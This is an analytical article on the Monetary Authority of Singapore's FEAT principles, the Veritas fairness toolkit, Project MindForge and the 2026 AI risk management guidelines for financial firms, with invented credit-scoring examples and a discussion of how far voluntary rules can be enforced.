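# The legacy and critiques of Sopnendu Mohanty's FEAT and Veritas approach to financial AI

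## What FEAT and Veritas asked of financial firms

The FEAT (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) principles are fourteen voluntary principles on how financial firms in Singapore should use artificial intelligence and data analytics. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published them on 12 November 2018. *Meet FEAT* (2018), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, said they were believed to be the first such guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator. A year later MAS began Veritas, an industry initiative that turned the principles into assessment methods, case studies and software. Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's first Chief FinTech Officer, regularly spoke for the initiative. MAS later issued AI risk management guidelines in October 2026.

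### The fourteen principles

The principles apply to "AIDA-driven decisions", where AIDA is MAS's abbreviation for AI and data analytics. The standard example is a model that approves or refuses loans. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reprinted all fourteen principles under their original subheadings in an annex to *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*.

Four principles concern fairness. A firm's systems should not leave any person or group "systematically disadvantaged through AIDA-driven decisions unless these decisions can be justified". A firm may use personal attributes such as age or gender "as input factors" if it can justify doing so. The principles therefore do not ban any attribute or guarantee any group equal results. The firm should also regularly review its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias, and check that the models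 behave "as designed and intended".

The two ethics principles rely on the firm's own standards. Its use of AI should fit "the firm's ethical standards, values and codes of conduct", and AI-driven decisions should meet "at least the same ethical standards as human-driven decisions". MAS supplied no ethical code, so a firm with an undemanding code has little to comply with, although the comparison with human decisions sets some minimum standard.

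FEAT has five principles on accountability. The most consequential is probably the one on vendors, which makes firms "accountable for both internally developed and externally sourced AIDA models". An "appropriate internal authority" should approve the use of AI in decisions, and management and the board should know about it. Customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal it or request a review, and the reviewer should take account of verified extra data that the customer supplies.

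Under the three transparency principles, a firm should proactively disclose that it uses AI, as part of its general communication. It should also give customers, "upon request", a clear explanation of which data it used, how the data affected the decision and what consequences the decision may have. Firms typically make the general disclosure through website notices and the terms and conditions on application forms, according to the MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, a white paper by MAS, banks and technology companies. A customer who doesn't ask for an explanation may therefore learn little more than that the firm uses AI.

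MAS called the text non-prescriptive. OpenGov Asia, reporting on its release, gave its first objective as providing foundational principles to guide decisions.

### Who wrote them

In 2018 MAS set up a FEAT committee whose members included people from the banks DBS and OCBC, the insurer Allianz, the telecoms company SingTel and the exchange operator SGX. Finextra reported that David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, would co-chair it, and Fintech News Singapore named Hsieh Fu Hua as the other co-chair. The committee planned to seek industry feedback in the second quarter and to finish by the end of the year, which it did.

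Ravi Menon, then MAS's managing director, announced the FEAT principles. Connected to India's *Singapore introduces world's first FEAT principles to promote responsible use of AI* quotes him presenting them as a case "where the regulator and industry have come together to set guidelines" and calling the text "a living document". Mohanty's documented role begins later, shortly after the launch of Veritas in 2019. FinTech Weekly's report of that launch instead names Hardoon, by then a special adviser to MAS on AI.

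### The first Veritas method

MAS announced Veritas on 13 November 2019 as a framework firms could use to evaluate their systems against the FEAT principles. The first phase, in 2020, covered only fairness in credit risk scoring and customer marketing, according to slides published by Télécom Paris (2021). KrASIA reported that the Singaporean bank UOB and the company Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs and the nonprofit research body Gradient Institute worked on marketing.

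The principles gave these teams little guidance. In *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, McCalman (2021), a member of the Gradient team, pointed out that they do not specify when a disadvantage counts as systematic or which of the many mathematical measures of fairness a bank should use. Each measure carries an ethical position. McCalman compares this to hiring, where one employer sets gender quotas to offset past discrimination and another hides applicants' gender from the people choosing. Both methods have a claim to be fair, but they will lead to different people being hired.

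So the method leaves the choice to the bank. It consists of 18 questions for the people who design, build and run a system. They state what they think fairness requires of the system and how they will measure it, which McCalman calls staking a claim. They also supply evidence that the system meets the claim. An independent assessor then judges how closely the system follows the fairness principles. To choose a measure, the system's owners first identify whom it harms or benefits, how, and under what circumstances. McCalman acknowledged that this approach is limited because most standard measures only count harms. A cancelled credit card counts the same for a wealthy customer as for one who is short of money.

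The assessor checks the bank mainly against a target the bank has set. McCalman answered that outsiders could criticise the target if banks shared parts of their assessments with regulators, ethics panels, affected customers or the public. That is reasonable, but it depends on banks sharing their assessments, and McCalman could only hope they would publish, since the exercise was voluntary.

A large bank may have hundreds of models, and a full assessment of each would be unmanageable, so the depth of assessment depends on the model's risk. Models that only inform research might be exempt. Banks could rank the rest by complexity, autonomy, the damage a mistake would do and the number of people affected. The team meant the method to fit into model risk management, the controls that banks already use to limit harm from models that are wrong or misused.

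The Gradient team and its partners built a synthetic marketing system for a personal loan as a test case. They reasoned that if marketing leads someone to take a loan they would not otherwise have taken, it is partly responsible for what follows. They therefore measured how much the marketing raised the default rate above that of walk-in customers, overall and for groups at particular risk. The teams published only synthetic and open-data cases, because a real assessment would reveal customer profiles and commercial priorities. Banks in the team internally assessed similar real systems, but the published studies do not show how the method performed on them.

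### From fairness to all four principles

MAS announced the end of the first phase on 6 January 2021. The consortium would next work on insurance, adapting the fairness method to life and health underwriting and developing a method for ethics and accountability in fraud detection.

In February 2022 MAS released five papers from the consortium and the first version of the Veritas Toolkit, which is open-source software. The papers included an assessment method covering all of FEAT. The MindForge Consortium outlines the method in five steps, numbered from zero. Step zero concerns the firm as a whole. The other four follow a single system from its context and design, through data preparation and model building and validation, to deployment and monitoring. The steps include 13 general questions, 13 on fairness, eight on ethics and accountability and 17 on transparency. A firm has to answer the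 ethics and accountability questions in step zero before the others on that topic.

The first toolkit covered only fairness. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*, the second version, released on 26 June 2023, improved the fairness method and added ethics, accountability and transparency. By then the consortium had 31 members. Fintech News Singapore listed Accenture and Bank of China as the main developers and BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB as pilot testers. A companion paper drew lessons from seven institutions.

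The software computes only part of this. On PyPI, a public index of Python software, the documentation for a later version of the toolkit describes functions that return a fairness and transparency diagnosis. Ethics and accountability depend on matters such as whether the right person approved a system, which cannot be calculated from loan data. Developers have since reworked the toolkit as a PyPI plug-in for AI Verify, Singapore's general framework for testing AI, and the AI Verify Foundation has promoted the combination to the financial industry.

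### An invented credit example

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. All the figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Applicants who would repay | 480 | 280 |
| Approved, would repay | 384 | 196 |
| Approved, would not repay | 36 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 420 / 600 = 70% | 220 / 400 = 55% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 384 / 480 = 80% | 196 / 280 = 70% |

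The approval rate, the share of applicants who get a loan, differs by 15 percentage points between the two groups. The last row shows the true positive rate, the share of applicants who would repay that get a loan. The Philadelphia Fed describes raising this rate as "giving credit where it's due". Here the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points.

The two gaps differ partly because 80% of applicants in group A would repay, compared with 70% in group B. The lender approves 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 30% of those who would not. At those rates, it would approve 65% of group B. The mix of applicants therefore accounts for about five points of the 15-point gap in approval rates, and the other ten remain. A lender that cares only about the approval rate would try to close all 15. A lender that cares about creditworthy applicants would look for the 28 people in group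 B who would repay and would have received a loan at group A's rate.

A third measure, the default rate among approved borrowers, is 8.6% in group A and 10.9% in group B. Someone looking only at defaults might draw the opposite conclusion, that the lender is lenient with group B.

The table also shows how many of the refused applicants, 180 in each group, would have repaid. A real lender never observes this and has to estimate it. In the example, 84 of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid. If the lender estimated 60 instead, group B's approval rate among those who would repay would rise to 196 out of 256, or about 77%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from ten points to about three, even though no decision had changed. The measure that sounds fairer to creditworthy applicants therefore depends more on the lender's own assumptions.

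Under Veritas, the firm chooses both the measure and the acceptable gap. In the first toolkit's sample code on PyPI, the user enters a threshold and the measure "equal opportunity", the toolkit's name for comparing true positive rates. In the sample command for the AI Verify plug-in, the user still enters the threshold but leaves the measure on an automatic setting. If the firm accepted a gap of up to 12 points, the invented lender would fail on approval rates but pass on equal opportunity. McCalman defended this freedom on the grounds that no jurisdiction had yet prescribed measures for particular circumstances, and that doing so might be neither possible nor wise. A bank can strongly influence the result by picking a convenient measure, although the independent assessor can still question the evidence.

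### Project MindForge

Veritas was developed around models that score or classify people. Its methods fit generative AI, which produces text and other content, less well, so MAS responded with another project, MindForge. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* dates the announcement to 22 June 2023, four days before the second toolkit, and describes the project as driven by Veritas. The first members were MAS, six banks (Citi, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB), the Association of Banks in Singapore, Accenture, Google and Microsoft.

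Their white paper assessed how well each FEAT principle would hold up. Most remained sound as principles but were difficult to apply. For example, regular review of data and models is "conceptually adequate but may not be practically effective", because the bank often has no access to the data an outside company used to train the model. The vendor principle is harder still to apply, because a bank that answers for a model it can neither inspect nor change takes on a risk it does not control. The MindForge Consortium concluded that banks would have to get the necessary transparency from their suppliers. It also suggested widening the first fairness principle to cover a system's whole life, since bias can enter through design and training data as well as through decisions.

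The consortium sorted the risks of generative AI under seven headings. Four correspond to the FEAT principles. The other three, which a bank could miss if it worked from FEAT alone, are legal and regulatory risk, monitoring and stability, and cyber and data security.

### How far the approach is Mohanty's

Mohanty came to MAS after 12 years at Citibank. According to WatersTechnology's *Singapore's MAS Appoints Former Citi Head To Lead New Fintech Group*, the group he was appointed to lead was to draw up both development strategies and regulatory policies for technology. His statements on AI reflect both tasks, and in them he mostly presented responsibility as a condition of growth. In May 2020 he called responsible use "a prerequisite for the greater adoption of AI in the financial sector", as OpenGov Asia reported, and described Veritas as "a mathematical way to validate" systems against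 FEAT. The second description overstates the role of mathematics, which starts only after a bank has made the ethical choice that McCalman describes.

In later statements, Mohanty stressed industry's role. When the five papers appeared in 2022, he said in MAS's announcement that they showed "collaborative public-private partnership". In 2023 he said it was critical for institutions to have "robust frameworks for the responsible use of AI", in a statement carried by Caproasia (2023), and told Finextra's readers something similar about generative AI. He also signed the foreword to the MindForge white paper, which he presented as "a private sector perspective".

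Mohanty now heads the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), so his views since leaving MAS are not detached. Lim (2025) reports in *Banks should stop using AI to 'fire hundreds of people'* that MAS backs GFTN, which advises emerging markets and holds up Singapore as a model. In an interview published by SMBC Group (2025), which notes that he still advises MAS, Mohanty endorsed FEAT and MAS's "cooperative regulatory framework". He argued for "context-sensitive policies that balance innovation with appropriate safety measures", and said his years as a regulator had taught him how hard that balance is to find.

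A few months later, Mohanty's *Why banks should leverage AI to serve more than the affluent* (2025) called for bias testing, human oversight and channels for appealing major decisions. These clearly overlap with FEAT, though he did not mention it. The article also urges banks to lend on the basis of behavioural data instead of collateral, which would make the fairness principles much harder to meet because such data can act as a proxy for personal attributes. In these statements Mohanty argues for cooperation and balance, which are compatible with either voluntary or binding rules. He does not argue in any of them that voluntary rules work better.

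It seems fair to call the approach Mohanty's because he was its regular public advocate from 2020 and led MAS's financial technology work while the consortium built the tools, but not to credit him as its author. Hardoon and Hsieh chaired the committee behind FEAT, and staff at banks, insurers and technology firms did much of the work on the Veritas methods. MAS kept to the approach after Mohanty left. In *Creating the future of finance*, a speech to the Singapore FinTech Festival, MAS's current managing director, Chia (2025), said the regulator "did not run ahead of innovation with prescriptive regulation". Chia explained that MAS had first worked out the risks with industry through MindForge and only then proposed guidelines.

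## The 2024 review of banks and the 2026 guidelines

MindForge set out the risks of generative AI in 2023. In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks controlled the risks of their AI models in general, and it published the results that December in an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper is probably the best public evidence on whether banks took up FEAT and Veritas. In its conclusion, MAS said it was considering guidance for all financial firms that would build on the areas the paper covered. That guidance became the guidelines of October 2026.

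### What the review could find

MAS wanted to "gather good practices for sharing across the industry". It reported what "most banks", "some banks" or "a few banks" did without naming the banks or saying how many it reviewed, so "most" could mean four banks out of six or twelve out of twenty. DBS, OCBC and UOB had all piloted the second Veritas toolkit. If they made up much of the sample, the results would be poor evidence of how other firms behaved.

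MAS also found few bad practices because it was looking for good ones. It did mention some, such as the small number of banks that still listed their AI in spreadsheets, which easily go out of date, but the paper doesn't show how often banks fell short. MAS nonetheless advised other financial firms to refer to the good practices when they develop and deploy AI.

The 2024 review covered fairness as one topic among many. MAS had examined FEAT more directly once before, in a review of how selected firms applied the fairness principles, published on 30 June 2022. According to Waystone's *Regulatory Updates June 2022* (2022), MAS looked at the firms' policies and how effectively they carried them out in actual uses of AI, made recommendations, and listed good practices.

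### Traces of FEAT and Veritas

The background chapter of the 2024 information paper presents FEAT, Veritas and MindForge as successive steps in MAS's work on responsible AI. Two later passages concern what banks did.

Most banks had written central statements on responsible AI, including guidelines on its "fair, ethical, accountable, and transparent use". The four adjectives match FEAT's principles in the same order, and a footnote refers readers to MAS's FEAT publications, though the wording may be MAS's rather than the banks'. Only some banks had also linked their principles to particular controls, and each control to the department responsible for it. Without those links, no one in particular is responsible for putting a principle into practice.

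The resemblance to FEAT is closest on fairness. Where AI could significantly affect individuals, most banks formally assessed whether its decisions could leave specific groups "systematically disadvantaged", the phrase in FEAT's first principle. The banks generally took four steps:

1. They listed protected attributes, such as gender, race or age, whose use in a model calls for extra analysis and justification.
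2. They checked whether developers had used any of these attributes to train the model, and from this they defined the groups at risk.
3. Where necessary, they measured how far the model's decisions disadvantaged those groups. MAS gave the fairness measures in the Veritas toolkit as an example.
4. Where necessary, they justified using the protected attributes.

In a footnote, MAS described one way to do the last step. The bank compares a model that includes the attribute with one that does not, then asks whether the model needs the extra performance to achieve its purpose, given the potential harm to the group.

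This applies FEAT's principle on personal attributes fairly faithfully, but the second step is weak. A bank that checks only which attributes were used in training may find no protected ones and stop there. Yet a model that never receives an applicant's gender can still treat women worse because of other data, such as occupation. MAS noted that the check could include such proxies if they correlate heavily with a protected attribute. The Veritas method seems less likely to miss a group because it begins by identifying whom the system harms or benefits.

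There is little evidence here that banks used Veritas itself. MAS cited the toolkit as one source of fairness measures but did not report how many banks had run it.

The paper has even less on FEAT's provisions for customers. All the banks had added a section on explainability to their development standards, which MAS said was important partly because a customer may ask why a bank refused them a service. FEAT also says customers should be able to appeal decisions and request reviews, but the paper has no section on either. This may be because the paper is about the control of models.

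### One credit model, step by step

Most of the paper's content comes from model risk management. Banks already had controls for their statistical models, and most of the banks in the review had extended them to AI. As a hypothetical example, a bank wants a new model to score applications for personal loans. The figures are also invented, but MAS observed the controls.

The bank first decides whether the model counts as AI. This can be unclear because banks commonly regard some techniques, such as logistic regression, as both AI and ordinary statistics. The bank then enters the model in its AI inventory, a central record of where it uses AI. The entry lists the model's purpose, its output (a credit score), its owner, the personal data it uses and the country for which the bank has approved it. A branch in another country can't automatically use the model, because its applicants may differ.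 Under FEAT, management and the board should know about the firm's use of AI, and the inventory is a practical way for them to find out.

Next the bank rates the model's risk materiality, meaning how much risk this use of AI carries. Most banks considered three things:

- **Impact.** A wrong score can deny someone a loan or cost the bank money, so the impact is high.
- **Complexity.** The model combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow than a logistic regression.
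- **Reliance.** This is high if the score alone decides the application, and lower if a loan officer does.

The bank gives the model a high rating. MAS set out no formula for combining the three criteria, which resemble those for ranking systems in the first Veritas method. But the Veritas team had designed that method to fit model risk management, so the resemblance does not show that banks took their criteria from Veritas.

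The high rating brings stricter standards for development. The developers train the model on past loans, using details such as each borrower's income and existing debt, and whether the borrower defaulted. Some banks would also require them to build a "challenger", a simpler model for the same task, and show how much better the complex one performs. MAS said a bank could apply its "most exacting standards" of explainability to credit decisions. The developers would then have to justify every input, and staff would have to be able to see which inputs most influenced a given score.

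The bank next assesses fairness. Suppose the model produces the 10-point gap between creditworthy applicants in the earlier example. If the bank accepts a gap of up to 12 percentage points, the model passes. MAS wrote that developers and validators should agree on performance thresholds and document them. If the bank does the same for its fairness threshold, the validators also have to accept the 12-point limit, which gives some protection against a convenient choice.

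Because the model has a high materiality rating, people who did not build it then validate it. One bank in the review required independent validation for all its AI. Most of the others required it only for AI of higher materiality and used peer review for the rest, usually by another development team in the same unit. The rating therefore often determines whether a model is independently validated, and developers in a hurry have a reason to argue for a low rating.

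Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it for drift, such as a change in the kind of people who apply. One common measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into bands and compares the share in each band now, *a*, with the share when it developed the model, *e*. It then adds up the results for all the bands:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose 30% of applicants originally had low incomes, 40% middle incomes and 30% high incomes. A year later the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%, which gives an index of about 0.11. If the bank has set an early warning at 0.10 and a retraining threshold at 0.25, staff investigate but do not yet retrain the model.

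The index shows only that the applicants have changed. The scores may still be accurate, or they may have become unfair to one group. Banks therefore also monitored fairness measures, but this is slow for loans because the bank has to wait to see who repays.

If the bank retrains the model on newer data, checking its performance may be enough, but a fundamental change to its design may require a full revalidation.

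All this is harder if the bank buys the model from a vendor, who may not want to disclose the training data or the algorithm. Banks were "exploring" remedies, which suggests that they had not yet solved the problem. They tested vendors' models on their own data, prepared backup systems and rewrote contracts to include a right to audit and notice of any new AI in a product. The MindForge consortium had identified the same problem a year earlier.

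### From consultation to final text

MAS published a draft of the guidelines on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft set out supervisory expectations, which are practices that a regulator tells firms it will look for but does not legally require. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* lists the draft's four areas as AI oversight, key risk management systems and policies, life cycle controls, and capability and capacity. The first three correspond, in the same order, to the main chapters of the 2024 information paper. The guidelines thus take their structure from model risk management rather than from FEAT's four headings.

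The draft was also more demanding in tone than FEAT, which MAS had called non-prescriptive. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters judged the proposals generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still expected the detailed controls to require "major compliance uplift exercises" from firms in Singapore.

While MAS was considering the comments, MindForge produced an AI risk management toolkit, which MAS published on 20 March 2026. The toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). It consists mainly of a handbook, with case studies in a supplement. The handbook gives detailed, practical guidance on implementing AI risk management frameworks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).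 The consortium also wrote a handbook for executives to help firms implement the guidelines, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

After FEAT came out in November 2018, firms waited more than two years for the first Veritas method. The 2026 handbook, by contrast, came out more than six months before the guidelines it was meant to explain. The drawback is that it was based on a draft of them.

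MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to MAS, respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and each firm is to decide how best to meet them given the nature and scale of its AI use.

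### Boards, life cycle controls and vendors

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists key expectations for firms. They should strengthen oversight of AI risks by making clear who is accountable, manage those risks throughout the AI life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk.

The guidelines expect much more of boards than FEAT did. Under FEAT, an appropriate internal authority had to approve the firm's use of AI, but management and the board only had to be aware of it. Under the guidelines, Tan reported, the board and senior management should oversee AI risks effectively. That includes setting frameworks, policies and procedures, as well as a clear risk appetite, meaning how much AI risk the firm is willing to take. The invented bank's directors would have to decide, for example, whether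 the bank may refuse a loan based on a score alone.

Life cycle controls apply from a system's design until the firm stops using it. The corresponding chapter of the 2024 information paper covers data management, model selection, testing, explainability, fairness, documentation, validation, monitoring and changes to the system. The invented credit model went through roughly the same steps.

The rule on vendors is the clearest continuation of FEAT, which already held firms accountable for models they obtained from outside. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the new guidelines make firms accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The wording seems broader, since it would also cover a chatbot that an outside company runs for a bank, though the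 bank may still be unable to inspect the chatbot's model.

### Two dates instead of one

The clearest change from the draft is the timing. MAS first proposed a single transition period of 12 months after it issued the guidelines, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines*. The final text keeps the draft's four areas but sets two dates. Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The first date applies to oversight and risk management systems, and the second to life cycle controls and capability, according to a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

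The order makes sense, because a firm has to know what AI it has before it can test it all. If Section 4 follows the matching chapter of the 2024 paper, the invented bank would need its inventory and materiality ratings by October 2027 and would have another year to bring its testing, validation and monitoring up to standard. The delay mainly hurts customers. If the life cycle controls include fairness, as they do in the 2024 paper, MAS will not expect firms to meet that part of the guidelines in full until almost ten years after it first published FEAT.

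The main unresolved issue is how to govern AI agents. The guidelines already cover them, but MAS plans to consult the financial sector again in 2027 on what additional guidance would be useful. It is working with industry first, as it did with Veritas and MindForge. Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, reported in July that MAS and financial firms were developing a framework for agents under BuildFin.ai, an MAS programme for responsible AI in finance. The first set of expectations will also take effect in 2027, so firms may have to apply general rules to their agents before they have specific ones.

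### Whether FEAT still stands

Commentators on the draft did not think it would replace FEAT. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025) that the guidelines "build on and complement these principles" and are more rigorous. There is less evidence about the final text. Xinhua's report does not mention FEAT, but it is too short for the omission to mean much.

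Judging by the guidelines' content, MAS appears to have absorbed part of FEAT and left the rest as it was. The guidelines strengthen accountability for vendors and the role of the board, and their life cycle controls may well cover fairness. However, none of the four key expectations concerns a customer's ability to ask about a decision, appeal it or request a review. FEAT covers all three, so it would still be useful to a firm that has to answer someone it has refused a loan. The principles seem most likely to remain alongside the guidelines, but only the draft's stated relation to FEAT is well documented.

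## Whether voluntary principles could be enforced

Neither the FEAT principles nor the October 2026 guidelines, which probably do not replace them, are law. The consequences a firm risks by ignoring either depend on how MAS classifies its documents.

### The legal force of each document

MAS sorts its regulatory instruments into eight classes: Acts, subsidiary legislation, directions, guidelines, codes, practice notes, circulars and policy statements. Only the first three bind firms. Most directions are notices, which apply to a whole class of firms such as banks, or directives, which usually apply to a single firm.

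| Document | Binding? | What can follow if a firm ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act or subsidiary legislation | Yes | Penalties set by the law, which may include prosecution | Banking Act |
| Notice | Yes | MAS can make a breach a criminal offence | Notice to banks on branches and cash machines |
| Code | No | Private reprimand or public censure | Code on takeovers and mergers |
| Guideline | No | No offence or civil penalty, but MAS may rate the firm as riskier | 2026 AI guidelines |
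| Circular | No | No legal effect | Circular on outsourcing cash transactions |
| Principles or information paper | No | Nothing specified, as neither is among the eight classes | FEAT, 2024 information paper |

Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* explains that codes lack the force of law but still carry sanctions. MAS could therefore have backed its AI rules with the threat of a public rebuke by issuing them as a code, without making them law. It did not do so in 2018 or in 2026.

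FEAT ranks below a guideline. The web addresses in the reading list of *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, the 2024 information paper, show that MAS files FEAT with its monographs and information papers but its technology risk guidelines under regulation. The OECD's *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, an entry in its database of AI policies, describes FEAT as a set of principles for firms "to consider".

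MAS has sometimes treated FEAT as more than a set of voluntary principles. A footnote in the 2024 paper lists it as an example of the "expectations on fairness" that banks face. The paper also counts information papers, along with notices and guidelines, among the sources of MAS's requirements and supervisory expectations. A supervisor could therefore have asked a bank about FEAT well before 2026, and the bank would have been unwise to treat it as optional.

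### What changed in 2026

MAS moved its expectations on AI risk into guidelines, a type of document with a stated consequence for firms. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* says that how well a firm observes other MAS guidelines, such as those on outsourcing and technology risk, may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of it. The same should hold for the AI guidelines. Ignoring them is still not an offence and brings no civil penalty, and FEAT has no more legal force than before.

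Suppose the invented bank from earlier never tests its loan model for fairness. Before the guidelines, a supervisor could ask why and point to FEAT, but MAS had not said what would happen if the bank gave a bad answer. From October 2028, if the life cycle controls cover fairness, the omission could count against the bank in MAS's risk assessment. That might bring closer supervision, but MAS still could not fine the bank for the omission alone.

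Lawyers often describe the guidelines as if they were binding. Linklaters wrote of controls in the draft that firms "must adopt", and Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) offered an overview of what firms "will have to implement". Digital Policy Alert lists "requirements" that "enter into force". This language overstates the guidelines' legal force, but it is probably a fair guide to how firms will behave, since few would want to tell their regulator that they had chosen to disregard its guidelines.

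### Penalties, supervision and other laws

The most obvious objection to FEAT is that it carries no penalty. MAS can reprimand firms, impose civil penalties, ban people from the industry and refer cases for prosecution. But it takes these actions for "breaches of the laws under its administration", according to a statement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Key Regulatory And Enforcement Actions Taken By Monetary Authority Of Singapore* (2025), and FEAT is not one of those laws. MAS does not appear to have punished any firm for departing from FEAT, and it is hard to see how it could have on that ground alone.

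MAS used FEAT in supervision. According to the consulting firm Deloitte, it carried out a thematic review of selected banks and insurers in 2021, which probably led to MAS's June 2022 paper on how firms applied FEAT's fairness principles. The review is some evidence for the reply that ordinary supervision can achieve much of what a penalty would. However, this supervision happens mostly in private, and MAS decides how hard to press each firm.

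Guidelines can also support action against individuals. When MAS issued guidelines on the conduct of key staff, Baker McKenzie wrote that MAS could use them as a basis for assessing those people and starting disciplinary or enforcement action. The AI guidelines might work similarly, because under them firms should have clear accountability at the top. A formal penalty would presumably still require a breach of some law.

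Another reply is that binding laws already cover much of the harm AI can do. This is a good answer for some risks. If a bank's AI misses suspicious transactions, the bank may break anti-money-laundering rules, which are binding even though FEAT is voluntary. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act also applies to the personal data that goes into a model.

The reply is weaker on fairness. A bank could comply with the rules on money laundering and personal data and still refuse creditworthy applicants from one group more often than those from another. Other laws might prohibit this, depending on the group and the circumstances. The banks' trade body asked MAS which attributes were protected in Singapore, which suggests that firms could not easily look up the answer.

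Customers may gain little from the change in 2026. MAS's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021) state that they are not "a statement of the standard of care owed" by firms to their customers. If the AI guidelines contain a similar clause, a customer refused a loan would struggle to use them in a claim against the bank. FEAT says customers should be able to appeal, but gives them no way to make a bank hear the appeal.

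### Who decides what counts as fair

A firm that follows FEAT largely decides for itself which groups to compare, which fairness measure to use and how large a gap between groups to accept. MAS presented this freedom as part of the design, saying in February 2022 that the fairness method would enable firms to define their systems' fairness objectives.

The groups a bank chooses to compare can determine whether it finds a gap, whatever measure it uses. Suppose a bank has 400 applicants who would repay, 100 in each of four groups. It approves 60 of the younger women, 80 of the older women, 80 of the younger men and 60 of the older men. The approval rate is then 70% for women, for men, for younger applicants and for older applicants. If the bank checks gender and age separately, it will find no gap. If it checks them in combination, it will find that the approval rate for younger women is 20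 percentage points lower than for older women. FEAT does not specify which check to run.

The case for leaving this open is that no single measure suits every use of AI. A false alarm in fraud detection and a refused loan harm people in different ways, so a bank may have good reason to measure them differently. MAS also generally left room for judgement long before it turned to AI. Its *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010) lists "flexibility for the exercise of judgement by both supervisors and financial institutions" as a consideration, along with shared responsibility and the balance of costs and benefits.

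This seems a good argument against prescribing one measure, but a much weaker one against naming the attributes every bank should check. MAS could publish a minimum list of attributes and still let banks choose how to measure the gaps. Without such a list, two banks can make identical decisions and judge them differently, and a supervisor would have little basis for calling either judgment wrong.

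### What the industry asked for

Some of the best evidence on this point comes from the firms. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) is a trade body with about 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. On 30 January 2026, it responded to MAS's consultation on the draft guidelines, supporting the principles-based approach but asking for many changes.

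Most of them would have lightened the load:

- **Low-risk AI.** ASIFMA wanted only a minimal inventory entry for low-risk uses and no mandatory documentation of how a firm selected the AI. It also proposed that firms could deploy AI they had piloted on a small scale before they finished evaluating and testing it.
- **Risk ratings.** Most members did not want complexity to be a main criterion. They argued that a simple model can do serious harm to clients while a complicated internal tool may do none.
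- **Committees.** The draft proposed a dedicated AI committee for firms with material AI risk. ASIFMA said most firms already had committees that could do the job.
- **Vendors.** Most firms wanted the guidelines to cover AI that they buy, but not AI that a supplier uses in its own operations or in delivering its service.

The proposal on pilots is the most worrying of these. A small pilot can show that a system runs properly, but it may include too few people from any one group to show whether the system treats that group fairly. The point about complexity is more persuasive. A simple rule that refuses everyone below a certain income is easy to understand but could still exclude many people who would repay.

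On fairness, ASIFMA asked MAS for a clearer definition of "protected attributes" in Singapore, guidance on proxy variables and "more concrete direction" on the scope of fairness testing and monitoring. It also asked what firms had to tell customers about AI and what form a suitable channel for redress should take. The last request suggests that the draft covered redress in some way, though press accounts of the final guidelines do not list it among the key expectations.

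These requests suggest that firms do not always prefer flexibility. When a regulator does not say which attributes matter, each bank has to draw up its own list and defend it without knowing whether the supervisor will agree. ASIFMA was inconsistent about this, however. It asked MAS to clarify when a firm is "materially dependent" on AI, then warned in the same paragraph against definitions that would limit firms' own judgement. It also reported that members were divided over an official template for the AI inventory because some feared it would become prescriptive.

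Flexible rules do not necessarily cost smaller firms less. Defenders of voluntary rules can argue that a small insurer with two simple models should not have to follow procedures designed for a global bank, and ASIFMA made a similar point about committees. But ASIFMA also asked MAS for more detailed guidance and tailored templates for smaller firms, to spare them unnecessary work. A small firm may find it cheaper to fill in a form than to pay specialists to interpret a broad principle, as a large bank can.

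### Industry's part in writing the rules

Firms that have to follow MAS's approach helped to create it. Bankers and insurers sat on the FEAT committee, and more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms joined the early Veritas consortium, according to *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, a project page by Gradient Institute, a consortium member. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners developed the March 2026 AI risk management toolkit, according to the announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). A reasonable concern is that these firms will favour tests they already expect to pass.

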